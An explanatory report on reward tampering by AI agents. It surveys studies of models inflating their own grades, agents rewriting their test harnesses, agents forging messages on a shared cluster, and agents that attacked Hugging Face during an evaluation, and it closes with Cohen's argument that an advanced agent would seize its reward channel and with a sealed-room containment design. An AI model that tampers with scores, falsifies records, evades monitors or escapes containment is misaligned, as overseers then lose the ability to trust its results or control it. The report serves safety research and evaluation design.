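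The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in real programming environments that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it with reinforcement learning, and it learned to cheat. When they later asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour, altering a checker instead of a score. Because the hints removed much of the search for exploits, the experiment doesn't show how long the model would have taken to find them alone.

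Training on human feedback afterwards only partly helped. The model behaved well in conversation but badly in programming tasks. Changing the instructions during training worked better. Instructions that permitted cheating led to far less misbehaviour elsewhere, while strict warnings against it led to more. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. Permitting cheating limits how far the misbehaviour spreads, but it doesn't fix the scoring code.

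Some models need no such training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found that models playing text versions of the *AI Safety Gridworlds* got high observed rewards while doing poorly on the hidden objective, even before any reinforcement learning on those tasks. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap. They also found that some apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task, so a model that fails to exploit a flaw might still exploit one it understood.

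### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested the simplest possible reward channel, a grade that the model gives itself. They prove that tampering is the best policy when the agent can influence the measurement behind its reward, keeps that influence at every step, and gains more from tampering than from honest work. Self-grading meets all three conditions. Each action pairs a response y with a grade g between 0 and 1. The reward is g, so a model that grades itself 1 gets the maximum reward even if its response is nonsense. By inflating its grades, a model can gain 0.8 per round if its honest grades would average 0.2, but only 0.25 if they would average 0.75.

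The experiment used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each trained for 500 rounds on one of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, or summarising a news article in one sentence. In the control condition, an external score set the reward and the model didn't grade itself. In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself but the external score still set the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them shows the effect of giving the model control over its reward.

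On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed low (about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition). Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting measure as the average grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. In the honest condition, it was about 0.55 on summaries and close to zero or negative on the other tasks. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summaries.

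The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so some of this apparent overconfidence may come from comparing two different scales, though this doesn't affect the difference between the conditions.

Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing in this condition, so Mistral may have just kept an ability it already had. As with Ring and Orseau's delusion box, tampering took up a separate part of the action, so the model could tamper without giving up the task.

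The models altered only a score, and the researchers noticed because they had the correct answers. Removing the link between grade and reward reduced the inflation, but more than half of it remained on summaries. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades anyway, for example to influence whether people deploy them, but their experiment didn't test this.

### Agents that rewrite their own test equipment

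A harness is the program around a language model that gives it tools, runs it on tasks and records the results. Self-improving agents repeatedly edit their own harness, test the new version and keep the versions that score best. An edit that falsifies the score can therefore make a version more likely to be kept, and versions built from it inherit the edit.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such edits in the published records of five systems. Four evolve agents or the workflows that agents follow. The fifth, ScientistOne, automates research and modifies its workspace instead of its harness. In one case of tampering, two lines in a much longer and mostly harmless change replaced the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

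| System | Iterations with at least one suspect edit | Average suspect edits remaining in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

These percentages can include careless bookkeeping as well as deliberate cheating. Wang and colleagues count any edit that breaks an obligation, such as keeping the stored score equal to the measured one or recording which version produced a result, regardless of the agent's intent or whether the edit improved its score.

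The auditor was also a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Wang and colleagues tested it by inserting pairs of tampering and harmless edits into real changes. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If its errors were independent, a change with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. That probably overstates the problem, because the harmless test edits were decoys that resembled the tampering in location and apparent purpose. False alarms would inflate Luna's count of tampering, but missed tampering would reduce it.

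The amount of legitimate code in a change made tampering somewhat harder to find. When Wang and colleagues pointed Luna to particular lines, it judged 89.6% of them correctly. When it had to search the entire change, its detection and false-alarm rates corresponded to about 84% accuracy on an even mix of tampering and harmless edits.

The systems' own selection procedures didn't remove the suspect edits, which an outside auditor found later by reading the code. HyperAgents and DGM ran for 80 to 100 iterations, and some suspect edits from the first ten were still in the final best agents. Systems that ran for 20 iterations or fewer accumulated few suspect edits. Longer runs give tampering more chances to enter and spread, but the systems also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of run length.

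### Two agents on one computing cluster

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) mainly studied whether AI models show consideration for one another, but one experiment also measured tampering in a real system. Two agents shared a small cluster managed by Slurm, a program that schedules computing jobs. The first agent's jobs filled the entire reservation, so the second could finish nothing unless the first gave up some of its time. The researchers ran every combination of five models in the two roles 20 times, for a total of 500 runs and 1,000 agents.

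Cassel and colleagues counted it as reward hacking when an agent changed its own jobs so that they didn't run as specified, or interfered with the other agent's jobs, including by sending fake system messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 222 of the 273 attempts. It made at least one in 61% of its runs as the waiting agent and in 18% as the agent that held the cluster. No other model exceeded 11% in either role.

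All five models attempted it more often while waiting, when honest work gained them nothing unless the other agent gave way. This resembles the calculation for Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, whose threshold for tampering drops as honest work brings less reward. But the agents in this experiment had no explicit reward to maximise, so the calculation applies only loosely.

Slurm's permissions blocked all 153 attempts to alter the other agent's jobs. Another 41 attempts to run jobs outside the scheduler produced nothing, because the jobs needed data and processors that only the compute machines had. No comparable restriction protected an agent's own jobs, and edits to those jobs took effect. Attempts failed where somebody had built a specific barrier, but the general complexity of a real cluster added no visible protection without one.

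The ten forged messages, all from Gemini, came closer to faking a whole situation. One told another agent that the simulation was over and that it should cancel its jobs as a final step. The targets generally recognised that such messages came from the other agent, because they arrived through the chat channel. In one run, a Kimi K3 agent received both invented reports of failures and a report of a real one. It told them apart by checking the scheduler's records, which the forger couldn't alter.

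The researchers also kept an independent record by logging the scheduler's state about every four seconds. They compared this record with the number of jobs that the first agent had apparently completed. For the second agent, they checked whether the first agent had actually freed the time for each completed job. Checking for results that have no legitimate explanation can catch tricks that nobody anticipated. Of the 500 runs, 46 failed one of the two checks.

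### When cheating changes the measurement

Evaluators of frontier models face the same problem when they measure ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs.

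| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's rule is to count cheating as failure, but this could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

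METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. In its examples, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests and found hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. These actions got around the tests without altering the stored score. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, but cautioned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate of cheating.

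In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, counting actions that were outside a task's scope or explicitly forbidden. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports such attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models.

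AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributed much of the variation to training methods. In one task, which the testers had misconfigured so that it could not be solved, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure. A security alert exposed the attempt, which AISI thinks might have worked on a less secure system.

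Asking the models whether they had cheated was a poor substitute for monitoring them. AISI found that they didn't reliably report their cheating and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Scoring programs also miss cheating that a later review can find. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of 464 runs that had counted as successes on Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks. In 16 of them (3.4%), the agent had looked up published solutions or overwritten tests.

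The same paper describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. The agent didn't have to solve any of the benchmark's real programming problems, which vary in difficulty. Like the program that prints an endless row of ones, the exploit doesn't have to become more complex as the task does. Because people designed this attack deliberately, it shows that the benchmark was poorly protected against tampering, but not that models would tamper with it spontaneously.

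### Attempts, successes and planted opportunities

*Incident-Arena* (October 2026), a study of how reliably agents repair computer systems, reports whether agents try to tamper separately from whether the environment stops them. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counts as an attempt, which includes minor probing, and 0.85 or more counts as an exploit. An exploit counts as successful only if the agent also passes the task. In an earlier version of the tasks, one agent used a flaw in the environment to gain the ability to run code on the machine that graded it.

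Only the success rate of tampering attempts measures how well an environment resists them. Most published comparisons instead rank models by how often they cheat. *CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gives agents tasks in ten categories, with opportunities to take improper shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) reported cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek models, and 78% for Grok.

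In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 other scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls their conclusions.

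The scenarios were equally complex for every model, yet the highest rate was nearly 80 times the lowest. Differences between models can therefore outweigh any effect of the environment. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on one test and 4.1% on the other, so the rate also depends on the test. Real systems contain opportunities that nobody planted, and *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the ones the researchers had planted.

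### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents found several such opportunities in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness couldn't be used to get the flag. The designers didn't know which tasks these were, because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is exploitable.

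METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, reconstructed what followed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they installed software through a shared service that didn't keep its users' activity separate, and they used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

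The agents had already found a way to produce the flag for any task, which took them less than four hours according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. As METR understands it, the flag alone would have earned a passing score. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also inspect the record of their actions and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check.

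The agents spent days trying to defeat a checker that didn't exist. They searched for other ExploitGym records that might reveal how the scorer worked, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer, not at stealing answers. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The agents planned nearly every kind of tampering. Some tried to tamper with the grading process, and others with the records of their own actions. A third group tried to replace the target program with an altered copy that they could break into, which would have falsified much of what the scorer was supposed to judge. They built such copies, but METR never saw one replace an original. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained some falsified entries, all of them small tests. During the period METR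 investigated, which ended on 13 July, the agents found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

The system's complexity both helped and hindered the agents. The shared service connected agents that OpenAI had meant to separate, and login credentials left exposed on the internet gave them a way into another company's systems. Working together also let them run experiments that no single agent could have run, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But the target programs, the official records and the scorer were separate systems, so an agent that controlled one still had to deal with the others, and it couldn't see the scorer at all.

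This is unusually direct evidence that uncertainty about a checker can deter tampering. The agents had a working cheat but held back from relying on it because they expected somebody to look. But the same uncertainty gave them a reason to investigate the checker, which did far more damage than a few false scores would have. A designer can't assume that an agent deterred by the risk of detection will go back to honest work, especially if the task can't be done honestly.

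Hugging Face, an outside party with no role in the scoring, cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Axios reported that the company analysed the attack with an open-weight Chinese model after safety restrictions on American models hindered its work. METR delegated much of its analysis of about 1,300 long transcripts to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its automated search for falsified entries missed cases the investigators knew about. More sophisticated falsification would have been harder to detect, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed some.

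### Separating complexity from capability

*SpecBench* (2026) provides the best evidence that checkers become weaker as a system grows. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

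*SpecBench* interprets this gap as reward hacking. It could also reflect inability, because a weak agent might write parts that work separately but fail together, without trying to game the tests. The larger gaps in smaller models fit that explanation. In either case, as the program grew, the visible tests became a worse guide to whether it worked, and developers rely on such tests more when there is too much code to read.

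ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, avoids this ambiguity. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) explains that the benchmark's tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by breaking a rule. Passing therefore can't be a sign of honest skill, and an agent that fails isn't counted as cheating.

The growing number of incidents doesn't clearly show the effect of complexity either, because newer agents are more capable than older ones and people also give them longer tasks, more tools and larger systems to work in. AISI and Gray Swan compared different models on the same tests, and Cassel and colleagues compared the same models in two roles. None of them kept the model and the method of tampering fixed while making the surrounding software more complex, so their results don't show the effect of complexity alone.

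All the counts also leave out undetected tampering. Suppose a model tampers in 10% of runs and a monitor catches 80% of those cases. The reported rate is 8%. If a later model tampers in 20% of runs but the monitor catches only 20% of those cases, the reported rate drops to 4% even though tampering has doubled.

METR raises this possibility in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because this suggested OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. METR could become more worried if later models showed much less visible misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on *CheatBench*, likewise told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate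 of 0.8% is therefore reassuring only if Gray Swan's tests would have caught most of the model's misbehaviour.

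## Whether the reward channel can be put out of reach

The agents that edited their own scores could do so because they had access to the scoring code. Designers could try to put that code where no available action can change it, which would make tampering impossible rather than just difficult. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give reasons to expect this to fail against a sufficiently advanced agent. Two of them had earlier helped design a sealed room that may be the best argument that it could work.

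### A box and a camera

The argument starts with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, so the designers have no trouble measuring what they want. They point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and gives it to the agent as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number and so make the world better.

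Two models of the world explain the agent's past rewards equally well, one in which the reward equals the number on the box and one in which it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the "distal" (distant) and "proximal" (nearby) models in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. There are other proximal models, such as one in which the reward equals the number that travels down a wire behind the camera.

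More data of the same kind can't show which model is right. If the agent starts out believing that the distal model is a thousand times as likely as the other, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after a million rewards received without tampering, because both models predicted every one of them. But the agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The reward comes out as 1, which rules out the distal model and gives the agent a reason to keep the paper there.

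Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how long the agent will go on collecting reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, control of the camera earns 1, and the experiment takes one step, during which the agent forgoes 0.6. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of p and has T steps left, the experiment gains it an average of

p × 0.4 × (T − 1).

If p is 1%, the expected gain exceeds the loss from the experiment once more than 150 steps remain after it. An agent that cares about only the next five rewards would leave the camera alone.

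### The six assumptions

The full argument ends in something far more serious than a piece of paper. It concludes that the agent would take control of anything that could threaten its reward, at people's expense. This rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
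3. Such an agent is unlikely to start with a large bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
4. An experiment to tell the two models apart costs little according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

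The first four lead the agent to run the experiment, and the last two lead it to gain control and keep it. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen explains why an agent that already controls the camera would go further. If it plans over a very long future, it prefers a 99.99999% chance of uninterrupted reward to a 99.9999% chance, and its objective gives it no reason to spare the extra energy or materials, which people would want to use to grow food.

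Cohen thinks the assumptions can fail. He has designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second, because it judges each plan by the worst outcome among its plausible models and so avoids plans unlike anything it has seen. He also expects the third to fail for an agent that only plays chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler model than one containing the Earth, a computer that simulates a chess game and a memory cell that records the result.

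A complex task can make an agent more likely to consider tampering. Suppose the agent weights models by their length, as AIXI does. If the chess agent needs 100,000 extra bits to describe the computer and its surroundings, it will never find the experiment worthwhile. But an office robot may need a detailed model of cameras and computers to do its job, so the proximal model might take only 20 extra bits, giving it a probability of about one in a million. By the formula above, the experiment then becomes worthwhile once about 1.6 million steps remain, which is 18 days at one step per second.

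### From "not ruled out" to "probably possible"

The fifth assumption is that no reward channel is out of reach. One argument for it is that extra actions never remove options, since an agent can decline to use them. Extra actions also greatly increase the number of possible plans. An agent that writes 1,000-character messages using 100 different symbols has 10²⁰⁰⁰ messages to choose from, and it needs only one that works.

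Having many possible plans doesn't guarantee that any of them works. A robot with four possible moves has about 10⁶⁰² plans of 1,000 steps, and none of them opens a locked safe in another city unless a person or a machine there responds to what the robot does. Whether a plan can work depends on how much of the world the agent's actions can affect. An agent that writes text can affect a great deal, because text influences people, who can do almost anything.

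The absence of an impossibility proof is also weak evidence that a system is insecure. Such proofs are hard to produce, so most secure systems don't have one either. Suppose 99% of secure systems and all insecure ones lack a proof. Learning that a system lacks one multiplies the odds that it is insecure by only 1.01. The assumption is somewhat stronger than this, because "conceivable" requires that no such argument could be found, not just that nobody has found one. In practice, though, people usually know only the latter.

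A useful agent with many actions would be an exception to the rule if there were a convincing argument that it couldn't reach its reward channel, and Cohen thinks the sealed room could provide such an exception. If capable adversaries attacked the channel for a long time and failed, that would also count against the assumption. But the assumption is hard to refute by experiment, because its defenders could always reply that a more advanced agent would have succeeded.

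The assumption works better as a rule about the burden of proof than as a general claim about what is possible, where it adds little to the fact that nobody has proved the opposite. A designer about to switch on a potentially dangerous agent has good reason to assume that an unproven barrier will fail. Evidence that a particular channel is open has to come from real systems, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents found unplanned routes between computers.

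### Objections and replies

The hosts of Hear This Idea objected that engineers could make the wires tamper-proof. Cohen replied that his argument already assumes tampering is so hard that the agent would have to take over the world to do it securely. If it tried anything less, people would notice and shut it down.

This prompted the objection that an agent able to take over the world could more easily edit its own memory so that it always contained the maximum reward. Cohen answered that the edit alone would be a poor plan, since somebody might switch the computer off the next day. To maximise its reward over the long term, the agent would also have to stop people from interfering. The reply is persuasive for an agent with a long horizon and an accurate model of the people around it, but less so for cruder agents, which may tamper without considering whether anyone will shut them down.

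Another suggestion was to teach the agent the difference by having designers hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen pointed out that the data would still fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward equals whatever the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. Each such lesson lengthens the proximal model, so enough of them might create the large bias that the third assumption rules out. He would like researchers to investigate this.

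The hosts also pointed out that large, capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard, but his claim is about agents well beyond human ability. He thinks it extremely unlikely that such agents are too difficult to build, though he allows that they could be 80 years away. He also doesn't expect other advanced AI systems to be reliable guards. If they also seek reward, an agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse.

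Turner's argument that reward need not become an agent's goal challenges the first assumption. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must treat the score, an observation it could interfere with, as evidence of what it should be trying to do. He thinks the comparison with human evolution is weak because evolution is slow and learns only from what has happened. It has had little time to respond to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world could work out their effects in advance.

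### Flaws in complicated systems

Amodei and colleagues make a different argument against the barrier, based on engineering experience. They reason that just as bugs become much more likely as a program grows, workable attacks on a reward function should become much more likely as the agent and its available strategies become more complex. They note that a player can in principle run arbitrary code from within the game Super Mario.

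One of their examples shows how the physical world can add routes that are missing from a design. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, was supposed to produce a circuit that keeps time. Instead, it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer, which wasn't part of the design.

A simple calculation shows how quickly small risks add up. If a system has n independent parts, and each has a probability f of containing a flaw that the agent could exploit, the chance of at least one such flaw is

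1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 0.1%, this gives:

| Number of parts | Chance of at least one exploitable flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

To reduce the total risk for 1,000 parts to 1%, engineers would have to cut each part's risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

The parts of real systems aren't independent. If all 1,000 parts are copies of one program, the chance that a flaw exists is 0.1% instead of 63%, but any flaw is in every copy. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs. If each pair has a one in a million chance of interacting badly, there is a 39% chance that at least one does.

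The calculation also assumes that the agent needs only one flaw. If it has to get through three independent layers of protection, each with a 10% chance of a flaw, the chance that it can get through all of them is 0.1%. Complexity helps the defender when it adds layers like these and helps the agent when it adds alternative routes. Many additions do neither, such as extra furniture in an office across town from the scoring program.

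Because it is so difficult to close every route to tampering, Everitt and colleagues change the agent's objective so that it has no incentive to tamper. The sealed room partly closes the routes and partly removes the incentive.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an idealised agent that they call Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. "Myopic" means that it cares only about the reward in its current episode, a work session with a time limit. The agent runs on a computer, disconnected from the outside world, in a room with one door and a human operator. The walls are meant to block every known way for information to get out. An episode works as follows:

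1. The operator starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. At each step, the agent displays some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If somebody presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step receives a reward of 0.
4. The operator leaves with whatever they have learned. Nothing more happens until an operator starts another episode.

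An ordinary reinforcement learner has a "dangerous incentive" to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward, according to *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021). In the sealed room, power over the outside world would come too late to increase the agent's reward. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and, after step 40, the agent persuades the operator to leave and seize control of the company that owns the computer. Even if the plan worked, the agent would receive no reward for the remaining 60 steps, and its objective gives no weight to later episodes.

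Cohen says in the Hear This Idea interview that engineers could probably build a box from which taking over the world is "simply impossible", however advanced the agent is. Detectors could end the episode at any sign that information might leak. Such a box would violate his fifth assumption, because there would be a theoretical argument that the agent could not succeed.

The room still leaves the reward within the agent's reach. The operator types the reward after reading the agent's text, so the agent can earn more by misleading the operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to offer convincing solutions, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. They consider this failure tolerable because people can learn from it and try again. After discovering a bad answer, a better-informed team could return and ask the agent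 for the best argument against its next proposal.

The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

The agent can still perform well under these restrictions, at least in theory. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions while the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it consults the mentor less and less. However, the outside world benefits only from what the operator understands and carries out of the room, so the design would suit a research adviser but not an office-cleaning robot.

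### How a complex outside world helps

The agent has to learn how its world works, and it could learn the wrong model. By the time the door opens, the episode's rewards are stored in a computer's memory. The agent might suspect that its reward is the stored number, not the one the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data, as with the box and the camera.

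Cohen and colleagues deal with this by changing how plausible the agent finds each model before it sees any data. Every model is a program that predicts observations and rewards. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory to work out what has happened in the outside world. During an episode, it has only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, and its starting weight is proportional to

β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs only enough cells to keep track of the room. A model in which the agent's words set off events outside, and those events affect the reward for the same episode, has to keep track of both.

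Suppose tracking the relevant outside events takes 40 extra cells. With β at 0.5, the model that includes those events starts with about a trillionth of the weight of the model that leaves them out. If the events are more complicated and take 80 cells, the ratio drops to about one in 10²⁴. More data doesn't change the ratio as long as both models predict the agent's experience equally well. The complexity of the outside world therefore protects the reward channel by making the dangerous model less plausible to the agent.

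The amount of protection depends on the simplest accurate model that would give the agent a reason to interfere. That model could be far simpler than a model of the whole outside world. For example, a model in which the operator phones a technician, who changes one number, might take very few cells beyond those needed for the room.

Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the agent causes during the episode. Their theorem states that, with a small enough β, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models can be as close to 1 as the designers like. They prove this by showing that the model the agent selects eventually becomes accurate and, with a harsh enough penalty, uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. If every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than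 that, the agent can't be using one.

The theorem depends on that last condition, which is an assumption. Cohen and colleagues offer only indirect evidence for it. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning tasks, those in larger environments used more memory. This fits the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test whether a small dangerous model could exist.

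The theorem also assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting are among the possibilities the agent considers. To satisfy this, the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no real computer could do. The theorem further assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent. This is a normal assumption in computer science, but whether such tampering can happen is part of what a designer would want to know here.

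Finally, the guarantee covers only what happens eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the mentor can show the agent early on that its reward stops once the door opens. They expect the agent to learn this long before it learns enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but much less so for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before its first episode.

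### Verified software and its limits

The computer in the sealed room runs a formally verified operating system, which means there is a mathematical proof that the system behaves as its specification requires. For example, the developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, completed such a proof in 2009 for about 8,700 lines of code. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of memory, so a correct one can prevent an agent's program from writing to the memory where another program stores the reward.

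This guarantee is much stronger than what testing provides, because it covers every input instead of a sample. But it applies to a description of the machine, which can leave things out. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In 2014, researchers showed that in many ordinary memory chips, a program could flip bits it had no permission to write to by rapidly and repeatedly reading the rows next to them. On such a chip, a program could change a stored reward even if the kernel enforced its rules perfectly.

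Amodei and colleagues recommend verification, testing and isolating the agent from its reward signal, but don't expect these to catch every bug. They suggest it may be possible to build a small, highly reliable core that keeps the rest of the system in check. Size matters because, in the earlier calculation, cutting the number of parts that can affect the reward from 1,000 to ten lowers the chance of an exploitable flaw from 63% to 1%. As a backup, they propose trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that trigger an alarm and stop the agent if it uses them, although a capable agent might recognise and avoid them.

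Isolating the software also doesn't prevent false inputs, such as a photograph taped over the office robot's lens. The designers can put the camera behind glass, out of the robot's reach, but the robot could still hide the litter under a rug. They can't also put the floor out of reach, because the robot has to clean it.
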